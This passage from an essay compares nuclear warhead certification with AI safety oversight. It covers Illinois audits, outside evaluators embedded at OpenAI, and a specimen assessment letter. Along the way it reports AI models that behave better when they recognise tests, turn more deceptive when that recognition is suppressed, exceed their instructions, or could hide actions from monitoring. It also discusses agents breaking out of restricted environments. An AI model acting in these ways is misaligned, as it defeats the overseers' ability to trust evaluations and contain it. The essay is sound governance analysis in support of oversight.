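A laboratory director signs a technical judgement but does not decide whether to explode a warhead. AI companies tend to combine the two roles. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines list the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as the approvers of a training run. Thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well. More vetoes make it easier to stop a dangerous run, but when several people approve one, each can assume that another has checked the evidence. A company could keep the vetoes and still make one named person responsible for the technical judgement, preferably somebody who does not run the research.

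That person would need to answer a question that the company did not write, just as the directors answer Congress's questions about requirements that the military sets. In AI, the developer writes its own safety framework, and the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed it. The law firm Akerman points out that the law does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit every year. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must describe how far the developer complied, which is useful but does not show whether complying made the model safe.

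Congress's three-part question about explosive tests would be easy to adapt to AI. A signatory could state whether any further test is necessary to resolve a doubt about the model, which tests might be valuable though unnecessary, and how soon the company could run them. The second part may be the most useful inside a company hurrying to release a product, because staff could record that an experiment was missing without demanding a delay.

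So far no government body has set such requirements for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. The institute said it would help the industry develop standards but was not seeking to mandate requirements.

The rule that the secretaries must forward the directors' letters "without change" would transfer easily to AI. AI companies have secrets to protect, but so do the weapons laboratories. Illinois has adopted requirements that are partly similar. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must also post a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30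 days. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the audit report, but does not make clear whether they get the redacted version. If they do, officials will know less than the auditor about whatever the company chose to redact.

Developers already perform part of the last duty, disclosing whatever impairs their own judgement. Anthropic reports weaknesses in its tests in its system cards, and OpenAI's guidelines provide for dissent. Illinois adds an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. The person reporting gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors get a quarterly summary. The concern can stay inside the company, however, whereas the directors of the weapons laboratories have to include such matters in their letter.

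A developer also has to decide what counts as a finding. thezvi wants companies to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Engineers in the warhead surveillance programme likewise investigate a damaged part whether or not it has caused a failure. If a company counted only the attempts that succeeded, its record would improve every time it strengthened its safeguards, and nobody could tell whether its models behaved any better.

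### A rival team with full access

No outside reviewer of an AI company has powers comparable to those of a dual validation team, the rival laboratory's experts who check a warhead with their own codes. The Illinois auditor is the closest in independence. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the auditor mainly checks compliance.

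In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR, which studies dangerous capabilities, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

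OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This arrangement is better than having a red team report privately to a director, because readers will at least learn that something is missing.

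The access still falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy to hide things. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

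Outsiders have already found weaknesses that insiders missed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October finding several in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The company had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks earlier.

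Another AI developer could review a system better than a small non-profit, because it has the computing power and experience to repeat the work. But it would also learn a competitor's secrets and might profit from finding fault. AI companies would need an arrangement like the one between Los Alamos and Livermore, in which no money depends on the result. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could in principle host such reviews, under rules that keep the results from sales staff.

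Developers also use AI models to judge other models, which raises the old problem of shared mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. However, when Anthropic told Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript, they raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10, according to hugobowne in *Section 4b*. That result rules out strong favouritism, but an impartial judge can still overlook a fault it shares with the model it is judging.

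### A warhead cannot recognise a test

An ageing detonator behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected. AI models can often detect that they are being evaluated, an ability called evaluation awareness, and could behave better then than in ordinary use. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities.

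Some AI models already recognize when they are being tested. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Different measurements can disagree, however. Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors in Anthropic's main analysis but less often in results from Petri, an automated auditing tool. According to thezvi, Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

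Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic examined this in Claude Opus 4.7 by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Deceptive behaviour then rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. The company called the result moderately concerning and released the model. Changing a model's internals may have side effects, so the experiment doesn't show how Opus 4.7 behaves in ordinary use, but it suggests that the model's good behaviour in the tests depended partly on knowing they were tests.

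Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a set of tests would expose it 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But if a model with the tendency would recognise the tests 80% of the time and behave well throughout, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the tests adds little, because a model that recognised them once will probably recognise them again.

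OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track evaluation awareness and halt work when it passes a set limit. This is sensible as long as nobody trains models to meet the limit, since that training might teach models to stop mentioning tests while they still notice them. For a similar reason, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning during training.

Ordinary work is a better source of evidence because it contains no test for the model to recognise. A developer could draw a random sample of real tasks and inspect what the model did, much as NNSA withdraws warheads from service. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's internal use, and to examine whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. The second check matters because finding no attempts proves little if a model can plan them without leaving a trace.

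### Too little history and too little time

The weapons laboratories can check a simulation against an archive of more than a thousand nuclear explosions. AI developers have no record of the catastrophes they fear, and thezvi warns that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. But developers have a growing record of smaller failures. For example, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A shared archive of such incidents, with full transcripts, would be the closest equivalent to the nuclear test data, although it would describe models that developers have since replaced.

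The laboratories also understand much of the physics of a warhead, but nobody can calculate how an AI model will behave from a description of its training. OpenAI said rigorous safety cases are hard to write because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability." Predicting how a larger model will behave therefore means extrapolating from smaller ones, and the weapons laboratories trust their codes least when they extrapolate.

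A yearly assessment that takes 14 months is useful for warheads because they change slowly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by the end of the month it had developed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, tested it and cancelled its release. The company's head of safety systems said the successor was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's tests worked in this case, and the company acted on them, but an annual letter would have missed the episode. Each important AI model would need its own assessment, and another whenever its developer gave it more access.

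In some respects AI developers have the easier job. Software doesn't corrode, and every copy of a model is identical, so inspectors don't have to look for one bad unit in a batch, though any flaw is in all the copies. Developers can also look inside a model while it works, and they can run the millions of trials needed to support a one-in-a-million limit. But the trials support that limit only if they resemble real use and the model does not treat them differently from real use.

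Developers can also delay work on a system to gather more evidence about it. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the Drell panel wanted for disputed warheads in 1990, although OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough.

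### Could anything in AI serve as a margin?

QMU, the laboratories' method of comparing a margin with its uncertainty, requires a quantity that engineers can measure and a known value at which the system fails. For an AI model, an obvious choice of quantity is its score on tests of dangerous knowledge. The margin would be the distance between that score and the level at which the model could help somebody cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where that level is, and it depends on the user's skill and tools as well as the model. The score is also doubtful, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. The confidence ratio, which divides the margin by its uncertainty, would look precise but mean very little because both numbers would be guesses.

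Response time is more promising. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The response should therefore take about an hour. The threshold is the time an agent would need to break out of its restricted environment, which the company can estimate by having its strongest models try.

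Suppose the fastest breakout in such exercises takes five hours, and the engineers think this figure could be off by two hours. If the company needs one hour to respond, the margin is four hours and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If the next model works four times as fast, the breakout takes 75 minutes, give or take 30. The margin falls to 15 minutes and the ratio to 0.5, although the safeguards are no worse. A company that tracked this ratio would know that it had to respond faster before it trained the new model.

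This margin covers only activity that the monitors notice. The weakness that METR and Redwood found would have left staff with no alarm to respond to. Response time also measures only containment, which is one layer of protection among several, and a good ratio does not measure whether the model is aligned. No one has proposed a unit for alignment or a level below which a model becomes dangerous.

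### If there were only one project

A government might bring frontier AI into a single national project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. That would remove the commercial pressure to release models quickly and make it easier to give reviewers full access. It would also remove the competitors who now have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, and secrecy would probably shut out most independent researchers.

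The government would then have to create a rival on purpose, as it in effect maintains one for warheads by paying for two design laboratories. A second team inside the same project would be a weak substitute if it used the same tests and the same models to judge the results. It would need its own staff, computers and evaluation methods, and its own line of models, trained separately so that the two lines did not inherit the same flaws. Its budget should not depend on what it found. This would be expensive, and officials would be tempted to merge the teams to save money or move faster, as the Energy Department has encouraged the laboratories to share codes.

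The rival team's reports would also need to go to someone outside the project. If only the official running the project received them, he could ignore a warning without anyone knowing. A national AI project would need rules like those under which the warhead letters reach Congress.

### A specimen letter

An AI assessment letter could follow the warhead letters closely. The signatory would send it, unedited, to a named official and the responsible legislative committees before each major release and any large increase in the model's access. The right-hand column gives the position in late 2026.

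| What the signatory would state | Can anyone fill it in? |
|---|---|
| **Scope.** "This letter covers the following version of the model, with these tools, this access and these permitted uses, inside and outside the company." | Yes |
| **Requirements.** "The model meets the following safety requirements, which the company did not write." | **Not yet:** no outside body has set them |
| **Risk.** "The probability that the model causes a catastrophe in a year of use is below this figure, with this confidence." | **Not yet:** developers can offer only a judgement in words |
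| **Containment.** "We can stop a detected breakout in this time. The fastest breakout in our exercises took this long, with this uncertainty." | Yes, for the methods of escape that testers have tried |
| **Dangerous abilities.** "The model is this far below the level at which it could enable a catastrophe." | **Not yet:** nobody knows the level |
| **Alignment.** "The model's margin against serious misbehaviour exceeds our uncertainty about it." | **Not yet:** there is no agreed measure |
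| **Recognition of tests.** "The model mentioned being tested this often. It recognised tests without mentioning them no more often than this." | The first figure, yes. **The second, not yet** |
| **Further tests.** "These tests are necessary. These others might have value. We could run them by these dates." | Yes |
| **Incidents.** "We have investigated, or are still investigating, the following attempts and failures, including those that our safeguards stopped." | Yes |
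| **Objections.** "The rival team had access to all our data. Its findings are attached in full." | **Not yet:** no team has such access |
| **Limits on my judgement.** "The following matters reduce my ability to assess this model." | Yes, for those that the signatory knows about |
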